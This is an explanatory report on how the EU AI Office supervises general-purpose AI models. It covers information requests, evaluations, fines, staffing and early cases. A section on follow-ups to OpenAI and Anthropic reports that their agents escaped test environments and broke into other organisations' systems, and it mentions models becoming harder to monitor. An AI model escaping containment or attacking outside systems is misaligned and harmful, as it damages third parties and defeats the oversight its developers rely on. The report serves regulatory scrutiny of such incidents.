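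Money from enforcement will not fill the gap either. Article 75a lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on systems, but fines go into the EU's general budget. The Commission told governments that leaving the new supervisory work with national authorities would take the equivalent of 117 full-time staff across the EU, more than twice its estimate for the AI Office. This difference supports the case for a single supervisor, but only if the EU pays for the AI Office's posts.

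## What can the Commission do to a provider, and what has it done so far?

The Commission can demand information from the provider of a GPAI model, test the model, order the provider to change it or take it off the EU market, and impose fines. By early December 2026 it had sent several rounds of requests for information but had announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine. Article 88 gives the Commission, rather than national regulators, sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on models, which it does through the AI Office.

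### Requests, evaluations and corrective measures

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

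If the provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, even if the Commission has not first asked the provider for information.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let the Commission demand the model's weights (its learned parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and alter its state while it runs. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the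 Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could considerably narrow the choice of experts, because many specialists in testing advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

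The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three measures that the Commission can request:

- compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright, training summaries and EU representatives;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The Commission's power to request compliance does not expressly cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider had skipped adversarial testing, the Commission apparently could not order it to do the tests. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and then require mitigation, restrict the model, or fine the provider for the breach. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

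The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, so a provider that received such an order could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators had not granted it.

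The scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to RGPD's *Article 90*. The Commission may then use any of its powers over models to assess the matter, but it does not have to. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must support an alert.

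### How large can a fine be?

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, mishandles a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The ceiling on fines is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €200 million can therefore be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover, while the ceiling for one with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

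The text of Article 101 published by the European Commission sets no lower ceiling on fines for providers that fail to answer requests or deny access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The 1% ceiling belongs to Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and testing bodies, as the chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €100 million under a 1% ceiling, compared with €300 million under Article 101. A lower ceiling would also have given providers a reason to refuse to answer the Commission's questions when honest answers might reveal a breach.

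Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, with confidential material removed, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted file. Article 94 also gives providers the general procedural rights in EU market surveillance law. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach or, if the breach continued, within five years of its end. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

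### Powers that the Commission has only over AI systems

The Omnibus gave the AI Office several powers over AI systems that it does not have over models.

| | AI systems | GPAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of business premises | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Daily penalties until a company complies | Yes | No |
| Orders to preserve data | Yes | No express power |
| Recovery of enforcement costs | Yes | No |
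| Duty to publish decisions on breaches and fines | Yes | No |
| Highest possible fine | 7% of turnover or €35 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Without inspections or daily penalties, the Commission depends more on a model provider's cooperation. A very large provider might prefer one fine to handing over damaging documents, but it would be less willing to lose the EU market. The power to restrict a model is therefore probably the Commission's most useful threat against a provider that refuses to cooperate.

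### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the AI Office "very cooperative" until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

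The word "simple" could mislead providers. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91 contains no such category for models. A provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. However, the Commission seems to plan an intermediate step. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a provider did not answer, the Commission could send a further request before a fine became possible.

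Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also put questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

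Press reports differ on whether the figure of 30 covers only the copyright questions (Euractiv) or the first requests as a whole (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some. The lack of a request in August therefore does not mean that the Commission was satisfied with a provider.

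### The follow-ups to OpenAI and Anthropic

During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

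By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

In a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

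On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some earlier headlines had called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. It can ask questions, evaluate a model or request changes without opening them.

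Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The Commission has not announced this testing as an Article 92 evaluation.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

On 14 October, Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers disputed the Act's scope, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

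The main argument against applying the Act is that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that is still testing a model may not yet owe any duties for it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition is a poor fit for an agent that was supposed to stay inside the laboratory.

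Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to assess risks from the pre-training run onwards, which gives this view some support. A company can also have a duty to notify the Commission before its model is on sale, but that does not mean every Article 55 duty starts that early.

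The answer may depend on which models were involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI could hardly rely on an exemption for work done before marketing. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have a better case if it could link the incident to models already on sale, for instance by showing that the same security weaknesses exposed them too. Without such a link, the Commission would have little power under the Act over a new model used only by its developer, even if the model could already attack outside systems.

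The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report with it about another episode involving the company's agents. This suggests that OpenAI took the Act's reporting duty seriously, but a cautious company might file without accepting that it had to. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, which matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay".

OpenAI disclosed its breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. A fine for that breach alone would raise the unsettled question of whether the Commission can punish conduct from before it had that power. The Commission could avoid this question if OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August, or if OpenAI gave misleading answers in the autumn.

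### Who does the work?

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts differ slightly. Stan gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, said about 35 people worked on enforcement.

The policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models alone by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety and compliance teams together have 72, and some of their work concerns AI systems rather than GPAI models. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its figure is partly advocacy, but Christoph also considers the Office badly understaffed for its tasks.

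The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU budget. It had earlier estimated that the Omnibus's new tasks would need the same number, so the new staff may work more on supervising chatbots and platforms than on supervising models.

The European Commission announced in August that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support its work on models, including testing. The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool that people who work with providers can use anonymously.

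Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves, give reasons and, where possible, attach evidence. These requirements may deter a small company that depends on the provider it wants to report, although the Commission promises confidentiality. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision against the provider.

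The AI Office will also hold an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long they should stay, whether they should see models that the company uses only internally, and when a company could delay or redact their findings. Such evaluators might notice problems that a test just before release would miss. The Commission is only asking for ideas so far and has not proposed requiring embedded evaluators.

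### How quickly should the Commission act?

Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, urging them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The Commission official said the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

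In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent another letter, this time to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to develop ways to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The Commission could solve that problem with evaluations, but not with more requests for information.

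The US government is pressing the EU not to penalize American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Soares reports this as background to AI Act enforcement. There is no public evidence that US pressure has delayed a decision about a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and a fine on either would probably bring a similar reaction.

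Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. Its duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. By comparison, four months without a fine is normal. However, the Commission had a larger and more experienced team for the Digital Services Act, while AI providers have had a year of binding duties in which to prepare for enforcement.

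Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office send requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice, to establish early how well each was keeping its commitments. Cornelißen reports that the Commission instead sent its August requests mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with it. That saved a small team some work and gave companies a reason to cooperate, but outsiders cannot see what the informal talks achieve.
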